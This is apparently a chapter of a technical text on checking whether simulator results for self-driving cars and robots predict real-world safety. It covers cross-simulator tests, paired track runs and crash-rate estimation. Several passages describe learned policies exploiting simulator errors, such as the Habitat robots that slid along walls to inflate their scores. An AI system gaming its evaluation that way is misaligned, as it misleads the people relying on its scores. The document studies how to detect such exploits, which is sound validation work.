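If the policy trained with domain randomisation, a test within the same ranges mostly repeats its training. The test should also include values just outside those ranges, as Jakobi's narrow corridor did, or change something that stayed fixed in training. For example, a policy may have trained with many friction values but always with a tyre model that allows full braking and full cornering at once. Testing more friction values will not expose a policy that relies on this flaw, but using a better tyre model might.

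### When a drop shows fragility

A sharp drop shows that the policy depends on the setting that changed, but it indicates an exploit only if the original setting was wrong in a way that helped the policy. Only measuring the real road can show whether it was. If real dry roads have μ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the late-braking policy has been relying on grip that does not exist. If they do have μ = 0.9, it has exploited no error, although it leaves a dangerously small margin.

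An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that a driving policy can be fragile without exploiting its simulator. They tested a policy on rendered images after training it only on real ones, so it cannot have learned to exploit the rendering. In rendered views from the original position, its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, although it became noticeably worse at identifying roads and vehicles. In rendered views from other positions near the human driver's path, the score fell to 44.2. The policy identified roads and vehicles almost as well in these views as in the other rendered ones, so Cao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the unfamiliar positions.

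Fragility still matters for safety, because a real car will encounter unfamiliar positions and slippery roads. A fragile policy needs better training. If a policy has learned an exploit, developers also need to repair the simulator, or the next policy may learn the same exploit.

### The same scenarios in two industrial simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was minimal, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, an evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point to find dangerous situations. It produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the system also failed to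 detect the pedestrian.

They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator. Of the 229 violations found in PreScan, only 78 (34 per cent) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90 per cent) recurred in PreScan. A developer who had run only the second comparison would have thought that the simulators agreed well.

Of the 151 violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian moved differently and no longer came close to each other, and 45 because the system detected the pedestrian. The simulators also differed in details such as how the pedestrian's arms moved. The only consistent pattern of failure in both simulators was that the system missed pedestrians when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

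Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators. They had no real-world results for these scenarios, so nobody can tell from the experiment which simulator was right when the two differed.

### Searches that find false failures

The search in that experiment was itself an optimiser. It looked for scenarios with the lowest scores, so it would tend to find simulator errors that make a policy look more dangerous than it is, such as a sensor model that loses a pedestrian whom a real sensor would detect. This is the reverse of simulation optimisation bias, in which policies selected for high scores look safer than they are.

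Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how many failures recurred in a different simulator. They tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators, Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG, and searched for roads on which the car would leave its lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. They called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators.

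When the search used one simulator, an average of 47 per cent of the failures were valid. A method called digital siblings raised this to 65 per cent. It searches separately in two simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. The researchers' own method, MultiSim, reached 70 per cent. It runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search and directs the search towards roads that produce failures in both, so it spends less time on failures that occur in only one.

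If the other 53 per cent of single-simulator failures were all false, a developer who counted every failure would report about twice as many as there really were. But some may be real, since one simulator may correctly show a failure that another misses, so discarding every failure that occurs in only one would be unsafe. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which introduced digital siblings, reports that two simulators together predicted failures better than either alone. But it tested the predictions against a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular vehicle, not a car on a road.

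False failures also do not reliably cancel out exploits. A policy may fail a hundred searched scenarios because the sensor model is poor and still pass a braking test because the simulator overstates grip. Training the policy to avoid the false failures may even make it worse on real roads, for instance by teaching it to brake for pedestrians who are nowhere near its path.

### Agreement between driving benchmarks

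Planners' overall scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if their scores on individual scenes differ. In pseudo-simulation, a method introduced by Cao and colleagues, a planner first plans from a real image, then plans again from pre-rendered images of places where the car might be four seconds later. Results from places closer to where the first plan would have taken the car count for more. The researchers compared 83 planners' scores with their closed-loop scores in nuPlan and found a correlation of 0.89, against 0.83 when they scored only the first plan.

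This is good evidence that pseudo-simulation can stand in for nuPlan, which needs about six times as many decisions from the policy. It is much weaker evidence about driving on roads, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that pseudo-simulation predicts road performance. Both methods use nuPlan recordings and rule-based traffic, and both move the car with a kinematic bicycle model, so both can give full marks to a planner that takes a bend too fast for real tyres. The 83 planners also varied less than 83 unrelated designs would, because they came from five groups of similar designs, and ten of them simply followed a constant motion.

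NAVSIM and Bench2Drive have less in common. NAVSIM uses real images and mostly tests a single short plan, while Bench2Drive runs whole routes in CARLA. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight policies on both and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive driving score, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. The 0.45 correlation could easily be due to chance, because there were only eight policies and their collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5.

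The SafeDrive policy had the best collision score but came third in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank to penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful because they also say the version of the Bench2Drive score they used reports speed violations separately. Either way, a high correlation between overall scores is a poor basis for a safety claim if it comes mostly from how far the policies got.

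Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence if they could have made the same mistake. Suppose each simulator wrongly passes 5 per cent of dangerous scenes. If their errors are independent, both will pass 0.25 per cent of those scenes. If all the errors come from a shared tyre model, both will pass the same 5 per cent, and the second simulator adds nothing. A developer should therefore list the physics code, tyre data, traffic model and recordings that the two share before counting their agreement as evidence. Anything on that list has to be checked independently with a real vehicle.

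## Running the same tests in simulation and on real vehicles

A paired test runs the same policy through the same scenario in a simulator and on a real vehicle. The policy makes its own decisions in both settings, so a difference between the results can come from the images, the traffic or the physics, whereas replaying recorded controls checks only the vehicle model. Paired tests take far more time and money than comparing two simulators, but they can show which simulator is right when two disagree, and they can expose an error that both share.

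The clearest measurement of this kind comes from indoor robots, and it caught a simulator exploit.

### Robots that slid along walls

In the 2019 AI Habitat Challenge, research teams competed to build the best navigation program for a wheeled robot. The contest took place entirely in a simulator called Habitat. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether scores in Habitat predicted how well a real robot would do.

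Researchers scanned a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and built a copy of it in the simulator Habitat. They trained nine navigation policies by reinforcement learning in scans of other buildings, varying the sensors and simulator settings. Each policy then made 45 attempts to reach target points among cardboard obstacles in the simulated room, and 45 more in the real room on a small robot called LoCoBot. The real runs took about 40 hours.

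With settings close to the contest's, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates, which Kadian and colleagues call the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, was only 0.18. This is a Pearson correlation across policies, where 1 means that simulated and real scores rise together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The researchers also scored path efficiency, which gives a successful run more credit the closer its route is to the shortest possible one. For that score, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in simulation and reality.

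One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid round a corner was scored as if it had cut through the wall. The policies learned to exploit this. After the researchers turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, and the number of reversals fell from nine to five.

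Their published scores also give a rough idea of how much of the inflation was learned. Three of the policies had trained with sliding on, and their average simulated path efficiency fell by 0.20, from 0.77 to 0.57, when the researchers turned it off. The other six had trained without sliding, so they could not have learned to exploit it, yet their average still fell by 0.13. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have been an ordinary error that helped every policy, with a learned exploit adding a smaller amount. Three policies are too few to be sure of this, and those three had also trained without movement noise.

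Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. Their averages suggest that the effect is milder, and that a policy can learn an exploit and still be among the better ones available. On the real robot, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 for path efficiency, slightly better than the 0.55 of the other six.

### How certain the improvement is

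Nine policies are a small sample for estimating a correlation. A standard way to approximate the 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* is to convert *r* into *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of policies, and convert the two results back into correlations.

| Measure | Sliding | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
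| Success | On | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Success | Off | 0.844 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| Path efficiency | On | 0.603 | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| Path efficiency | Off | 0.875 | 0.50 to 0.97 |

Both correlations came from the same nine policies and the same real runs, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't mean that the improvement was due to chance.

The way the researchers chose the settings is a bigger concern. They tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off at each of 11 levels of movement noise, and reported the version with the highest correlation. They measured that correlation on the same nine policies they had used to choose the settings. This biases the reported correlation upward, as in simulation optimisation bias, except that here the researchers selected a simulator instead of a policy.

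There is a good independent reason to turn sliding off, since the real robot stops when it hits something. The noise setting is harder to justify, because the best version had no movement noise and real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect their noise model was wrong. A fairer test of the tuned simulator would use new policies in a different room.

### Ranking and calibration

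Even a perfect correlation would only show that a simulator predicts the differences between policies, which is its predictivity. It would not show that the simulated failure rates are right, which is calibration. Suppose that three policies fail 10, 20 and 30 times per thousand real drives:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Correlation with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures per 1,000 drives | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
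| Lenient simulator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Muddled simulator | 30 | 20 | 10 | −1 |

The lenient simulator ranks the policies in the correct order but understates the risk by a factor of ten. The muddled simulator gives exactly the right average failure rate, but a developer who relied on it would choose the worst policy.

A developer might try to correct the lenient simulator by multiplying its failure rates by ten. This works only if the next policy has the same ratio of real to simulated failures. If that policy learns an exploit that cuts its simulated rate to 0.5 while its real rate stays at 30, the right factor is 60.

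In Kadian and colleagues' experiment, turning sliding off improved calibration as well as ranking. Path efficiency in simulation had been 0.10 too high on average, and afterwards it was 0.05 too low. The error for individual policies could still be larger, as with one that scored 0.44 in simulation and 0.58 in reality.

A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose that each simulated score equals the real score plus an independent error. If real scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors one of *e*, then

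*r* = *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²)

If a simulator has errors of 5 points, the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.89 for a mixed group of policies whose real scores vary by 10 points. For similar policies whose real scores vary by only 2 points, the same simulator gives a correlation of 0.37. Developers usually have to choose between similar versions, so a high correlation across a mixed group can give them too much confidence in the simulator.

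The robot-arm experiments described earlier have the same limit. The Interactive World Simulator tests used 20 starting arrangements per task, so a real-world success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish good policies from bad ones, but not from slightly better ones. The reference simulator in the PrimeSim study also failed to distinguish between the three strongest policies.

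### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes running the same tests in simulation and with a full-size car. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that detects obstacles with neural networks. The team did not train Apollo on the simulator's score, so their experiment mostly measures ordinary simulator error, not exploits.

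In the single scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates in the road and walks on. In a detailed copy of a Californian test site, the team simulated 1,294 combinations of when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The team counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2 per cent of them. They then chose seven combinations to run at the real site, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

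| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases (3 cases) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (2 cases) | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs expected to be unsafe, 62.5 per cent were, and the car hit the dummy in one of them. Of the runs expected to be safe, 93.3 per cent were. These shares are very uncertain. Even if every run were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 24 to 91 per cent for the first share and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the second.

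The simulation correctly predicted whether the real run would be safe in 19 of 23 cases (83 per cent). Predicting "safe" every time would have been correct in 17 (74 per cent). It is therefore better to report unsafe runs predicted as safe and safe runs predicted as unsafe separately than to combine them into one accuracy figure.

One run that passed in simulation was unsafe on the track, which is the more worrying kind of error. The car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. If one in 15 of all the simulated passes were unsafe in reality, the full set of simulations would contain about 85 hidden failures, compared with about 26 failures found in simulation. The true number is probably lower, because the team chose many of the passes it tested because they were similar to failures. If the team had taken only simulated failures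 to the track, it would have had no evidence of hidden failures.

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. Someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and in one case the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. The team therefore took four recorded track runs, worked out when the dummy had actually moved, and simulated each run five more times with the corrected timing.

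The real and simulated paths then looked similar, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The team measured the largest deviation between runs on a scale that treats one metre of displacement as equal to one second of delay. On average, the simulated runs deviated from the real ones by 5 to 11 on this scale, and from each other by 1 to 4.

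Logs from the track helped explain the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo's planning was at fault, typically because it kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Comparing pass rates alone would not have shown which of these failures the simulator could reproduce.

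### Experiments with miniature cars

Small cars allow far more runs than full-size ones. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They tested three lane-keeping networks while distorting the camera images with effects such as blur, artificial fog or changes in brightness. They also deliberately attacked the networks in some runs. In total they did 642 one-lap runs, half of them with the physical car.

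Ordinary distortions had equally severe outcomes in simulation and in reality in 58 per cent of 285 test pairs. The outcome was worse in reality in 27 per cent and worse in simulation in 15 per cent. The attacks were never more harmful in reality than in simulation, and in 16 of 36 pairs they were less harmful. The simulator therefore underestimated the severity of some problems and overestimated that of others.

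Stocco and colleagues also examined 86 runs that succeeded in simulation. Twenty-five of these failed on the real car, and in 21 of those the car left the track and did not recover. But they had trained one copy of each network on simulated driving and another on real driving. The comparison therefore does not strictly test one policy in two settings, and some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two copies.

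The networks' steering commands had almost the same distribution in simulation and reality, but the cars' positions in the lane did not. Someone who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate copies by running the same two driving systems in every setting. One was a network that had learned to steer from real camera images, and the other used a depth sensor and a conventional planner. The researchers also added two intermediate settings that used the real car. In the first, the car received only simulated sensor data. In the second, known as mixed reality, it used its real sensors, with virtual objects added to their output. The table shows how many runs failed.

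| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced false failures in the first test and false passes in the other two. Using a real car made little difference as long as the sensor data was simulated. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so its real-world failures had come from perception.

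This happened even though the simulated car moved quite unrealistically. Its turning radius for left turns was 45 per cent too small. At low speed, a policy that keeps correcting its course can compensate for such an error, but it has much less opportunity to do so in an emergency stop. Miniature cars are of little use for studying emergency stops. Stocco and colleagues' car had a top speed of about 1.4 metres per second, from which a car can stop in about 13 centimetres on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8. Miniature cars are better suited to checking images and steering. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car with a simulated copy for this purpose, so that researchers can retest methods they first developed in simulators.

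Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, studied the related question of whether a policy's errors on recorded data predict how well it drives. They compared 82 versions of a driving network in the CARLA simulator. Two established measures of error had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the overall driving score. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. The researchers had weakened some of the versions by switching off parts of the network at random. This widened the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

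They then tested other networks on small real vehicles. Their measure was the best predictor of driving quality in short staged tests, but on longer outdoor routes a plain average of the errors had a higher correlation with the driving score. The study supports using uncertainty to predict driving quality. It does not show whether CARLA predicts real driving, because the real vehicles ran different networks from those tested in CARLA.

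### Evidence from full-size vehicles

There is much less published evidence from full-size vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality were made in 132 of them. But in 147 of the 235 studies, the reference data did not cover steering, braking or the car's motion. Those studies may be a good check of simulated images or traffic, but they cannot reveal whether a driving policy relies on simulated brakes that are stronger than real ones.

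*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes how Volvo Cars compared its own simulator with test-track runs in representative scenarios. The method included fine-tuning the scenarios so that the simulated and real runs matched more closely. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compared virtual and physical tests of driver-assistance features, with the aim of moving regulatory tests entirely into simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) reran events from on-road tests of an end-to-end driving policy and found that simulated and real measurements were highly correlated, although its examples are ordinary quantities such as distance from the lane centre.

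Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, uses paired tests as part of its safety case. It recreates real drives in detail in its simulator and measures how far the lorry's simulated path differs from its real one. Waabi reports an average realism score of 99.7 per cent for the simulator. This is impressive if the score covers difficult manoeuvres, but an average is weak evidence of how well the simulator reproduces rare crashes. Even if 997 out of 1,000 simulated drives matched reality perfectly, the other three could include every crash.

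In an interview with Tech Brew (2025), Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argued that a match between simulated and real tests across very many realistic situations basically proves that simulation and reality do not differ. Such a match would be strong evidence for the policy and situations tested. But a later version of the policy may brake harder or merge into smaller gaps, and so rely on parts of the simulator that nobody has compared with reality.

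### A protocol for paired tests

The developer should freeze both the policy and the simulator before the first run. If engineers change the policy after poor results on the track, the earlier and later runs test different versions, so the engineers have to start again with the new one.

Before testing the real vehicle, the developer should then write down what the simulator predicts for each scenario, including how often the policy passes in repeated simulations, how close it comes to other road users and how hard it brakes. Once people know the real result, they can easily find a reason to dismiss a mismatch, or adjust a setting until the simulation agrees.

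Engineers cannot measure a simulator's accuracy with the same scenarios they used to tune it. They need a separate set, ideally on different roads, that nobody looks at until the tuning is finished. If the results from that set lead to further changes in the simulator, the next test needs new scenarios.

Simulated failures are the most likely to reveal bugs when repeated on the track, but simulated passes matter more for a safety claim, because a false pass can put a dangerous car on the road. If none of 60 randomly chosen passes fails in reality, the true share of false passes could still be up to about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per run, so 300 runs would take 50 to 75 hours on the track, not counting the time to set up each scenario.

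Random sampling can therefore rule out frequent false passes but not rare ones. Developers can find more false passes with the same number of runs by concentrating on passes in which the policy was uncertain. In Stocco and colleagues' experiment, 21 of the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty failed on the real car, compared with 4 of the other 44. The sample still has to include some confident passes to find failures like those four. To estimate the overall share of false passes, developers must weight the two groups by their true sizes. Testing only the uncertain passes would have given an estimate of 50 per cent, when the actual share was 29 per cent.

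The sample should also include manoeuvres near the limits of the car and the simulator, such as full braking on a wet surface, a swerve around a soft dummy or a merge into a small gap. It should include the policy's best simulated results too, especially those where the policy left a smaller margin than older versions did.

Each scenario needs several runs both in simulation and on the track, because results vary between runs. Engineers can then repeat the simulations with the speed, position and timing they measured on the track, as Fremont and colleagues did. This separates errors in the simulator from errors in setting up the test. But they should correct only these starting conditions, because changing the simulated tyres or brakes to improve the match would be tuning the simulator again. They should also keep the original predictions, since those are what someone would have relied on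 without a track test.

Comparing the car's whole path, not just whether it passed, can reveal an error before it causes a crash. The policy described earlier brakes from 50 km/h and stops one metre short of an obstacle in a simulator with μ = 0.9. On a track with μ = 0.85, it would stop only about 36 centimetres short. Both runs count as passes, but the car has lost nearly two thirds of its margin on the track. On a slightly more slippery road, it would hit the obstacle.

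Finally, the developer should run a reference policy through the same paired tests, as when changing the simulator's settings. If the simulator overstates the tested policy's performance much more than the reference policy's, the developer should look for an exploit in the scenarios where the gap is largest.

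## Estimating a real crash rate from simulated and real driving

Paired tests cover only scenarios run on a track, but a claim about absolute safety requires a crash rate for all driving. That rate is hard to measure because competent drivers rarely crash, so developers want to estimate it from a little real driving and a lot of simulated driving.

### How many miles without a death

If a car crashes at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is e^(−λ*n*). This falls to 5 per cent when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* miles without a crash, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

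*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this rule to the US road death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that they do no worse than this, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent requires enough driving to record about 96 deaths, which is 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

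Robotaxi fleets have since driven distances on this scale, but with many versions of their software, and the 3/*n* rule applies to a policy that stays the same. Miles driven by last year's version are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two drive alike, and mileage doesn't measure that.

The rule also ignores everything else known about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it drives at all. Its author and colleagues therefore asked how much driving adds to that confidence. They found that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence.

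Suppose, for example, that a car is either a tenth as deadly as human drivers or three times as deadly, and that it drives 100 million miles without a death.

| Confidence beforehand that the car is the safer kind | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 99.5% |

Simulation is one of the main sources of that initial confidence. If a simulator error has inflated that confidence, 100 million miles of real driving will only partly correct it.

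### Running dangerous situations more often

Simulating ordinary driving wastes most of the computing time on uneventful miles. Importance sampling avoids this by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and giving each resulting crash less weight. If *P* is the natural probability of a situation and *q* its probability in the test, each crash in that situation counts as *P*/*q* of a crash.

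For example, another driver might run a red light at one junction in 100,000, and the tested policy might crash in a fifth of those cases. The true rate is then two crashes per million junctions, and a plain simulation produces about one crash per 500,000 junctions. If the tester makes the other driver run the light at every tenth junction, a crash occurs about once in 50 junctions. Each crash then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is still two per million on average.

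The most prominent use of this idea in driving is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They trained a neural network to decide which nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, when, and with what probability. Nearly all moments in traffic carry no risk and the network could learn nothing from them, so the researchers deleted them from the training data. This removed 99.8 per cent of the time steps in their basic experiment.

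That experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. In natural simulated traffic, the tested car crashed in 0.158 drives per million, and estimating this rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million drives. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed some 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but the number of drives needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights. An average is less precise when a few crashes count for much more than the rest, so reaching this precision took about 290 crashes in the trained traffic, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

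Feng and colleagues also tested a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate when the tester misjudges what is dangerous for a particular policy. If a situation that causes crashes almost never comes up in the test, the estimate will probably be too low until that situation appears, and then a single crash with an enormous weight will make the estimate jump. One of the training methods that Feng and colleagues rejected did underestimate the crash rate.

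### More simulated miles leave the bias untouched

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match, on average, the estimates from natural simulated traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, importance sampling will still produce estimates 2,100 times faster, but they will be wrong.

Suppose a policy crashes three times per million miles on the road but only twice per million miles in simulation, because the simulator's tyres grip too well. The table shows typical results.

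| Simulated miles | Simulated crashes | 95% interval, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 100 million | 200 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 10 billion | 20,000 | 1.97 to 2.03 |

The shortest simulation is the only one whose interval contains the true rate of 3. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and simulating more miles reduces only the variance. After 100 million miles, almost all the error is bias, so further simulation makes the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

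Developers can try to remove the bias by adjusting the simulator to match real crash statistics. The Michigan group's later work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes how. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers keep adjusting the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes resemble recorded ones in type and frequency.

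Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers take this as confirmation that the simulation is faithful, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they had tuned the simulation to match crash statistics. A simulator could also reach the right total with drivers who make too few mistakes but react too slowly to the mistakes of others. An alert driving policy tested in that simulator would encounter too few mistakes by other drivers, so it would seem safer than it is.

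Simulated crashes that match real ones in type may still unfold differently. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a crash generator that looks up similar real crashes before it creates one. The proportion of emergency responses was 22 per cent in its crashes and 32 per cent in real ones. Without the look-up, it was 12 per cent.

Such errors matter less when the estimated crash rate is far from the human rate. In the tuned traffic, Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so this figure leaves out mistakes in perception. Even if the simulator exaggerated the rate tenfold, Autoware's real rate would still be about 100 times the human rate. But if a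 driving system's estimated rate were 20 per cent below the human rate and the simulator understated crashes by a third, the system would actually crash more often than human drivers.

### Correcting a real average with simulated runs

A safer approach starts from real driving and uses the simulator only to reduce random error. *Sim2Val*, from researchers at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, does this with a standard statistical technique called control variates. The developer needs *n* paired runs, each with a real result *F* and a simulated result *G*, and *k* extra runs in simulation only. The estimate of the real average is

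*F̄*ₙ − β(*Ḡ*ₙ − *Ḡ*ₖ)

where *F̄*ₙ and *Ḡ*ₙ are the real and simulated averages over the paired runs, *Ḡ*ₖ is the simulated average over the extra runs, and β sets the strength of the correction.

The term in brackets shows whether the paired runs happened to be easier or harder than usual. If the tested car kept an average of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle on the road, 11 metres in the paired simulations and 12 metres in the extra simulations, the real runs probably took place in slightly heavier traffic than usual. With β = 0.9, the estimate becomes 10 − 0.9 × (11 − 12) = 10.9 metres.

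If the simulator adds five metres to every distance, the two simulated averages become 16 and 17, and the estimate is still 10.9. The bracket is zero on average, however biased the simulator is, because both simulated averages contain the same bias.

The best β follows from the variance of the estimate:

[Var(*F*) − 2β Cov(*F*, *G*) + β² Var(*G*)]/*n* + β² Var(*G*)/*k*

This is smallest when β = [*k*/(*n* + *k*)] × Cov(*F*, *G*)/Var(*G*). Putting that value back in gives

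variance = [Var(*F*)/*n*] × [1 − ρ²*k*/(*n* + *k*)]

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across runs. Without simulation, the variance is Var(*F*)/*n*, so the second bracket is the share that remains. The same formula can be rearranged as

variance = Var(*F*) × [(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/(*n* + *k*)]

The developer averages the part of the result that the simulator can predict over all *n* + *k* runs, but averages the rest over only the *n* real ones. Even a perfect simulator therefore adds no more precision than *k* extra real runs would. With a poor simulator, the number of real runs soon limits how precise the estimate can be.

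In its test on real roads, *Sim2Val* used 138 paired runs at intersections and 781 extra simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995. With that correlation, the extra simulations should reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − 0.995² × 781/919 = 0.16 of its original value, a reduction of 84 per cent. The measured reduction was 82.9 per cent, so the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real runs.

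The formula also helps to divide a budget between simulated and real runs. If a real run costs 1,000 times as much as a simulated one, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about 65 simulated runs per real run at a correlation of 0.9, and about 15 at a correlation of 0.43.

### Which results compare simulation with reality

Not all of the savings in *Sim2Val* concern real driving. Some of the largest come from predicting one kind of simulation from another.

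| What the experiment estimated | What it used as the cheap substitute | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest vehicle on real roads | NVIDIA's reconstruction of the same drives | 0.995 | 82.9% less variance |
| Path error in nuPlan with reactive traffic | nuPlan with traffic on fixed paths | 0.79 | 51% fewer paired runs |
| Speed-tracking error of a real four-legged robot | Simulation of the robot | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |

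When the correlation is low, the developer can train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the scene. For the four-legged robot, the network raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used a quarter of the paired runs, and the variance fell by only about 6 per cent. In nuPlan, the network raised the saving in paired runs from 51 to 58 per cent.

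The correlation of 0.995 also deserves caution. Each run replayed two seconds of a recorded drive and then simulated eight more, so all 138 intersections add up to 23 minutes of driving. The real distances had a standard deviation of about 12 metres across intersections, and much of the correlation may reflect junctions that were empty both in reality and in simulation. With that much variation, a correlation of 0.995 leaves a typical error of about 1.2 metres per run (12 × √(1 − 0.995²)). An error of that size hardly affects an average, but it can determine whether a car hits a cyclist.

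The other on-road measure was the distance from the lane centre. Every drive produces a value for both measures, but most drives contain no crash. If none of the paired runs contains a crash, every *F* is zero, and so is its measured covariance with the simulation. The formula then gives β = 0, an estimated crash rate of zero and a variance of zero. A developer who accepted these results would report with complete certainty that the car never crashes. *Sim2Val* says it is a method for averages and leaves rare, severe outcomes to future work.

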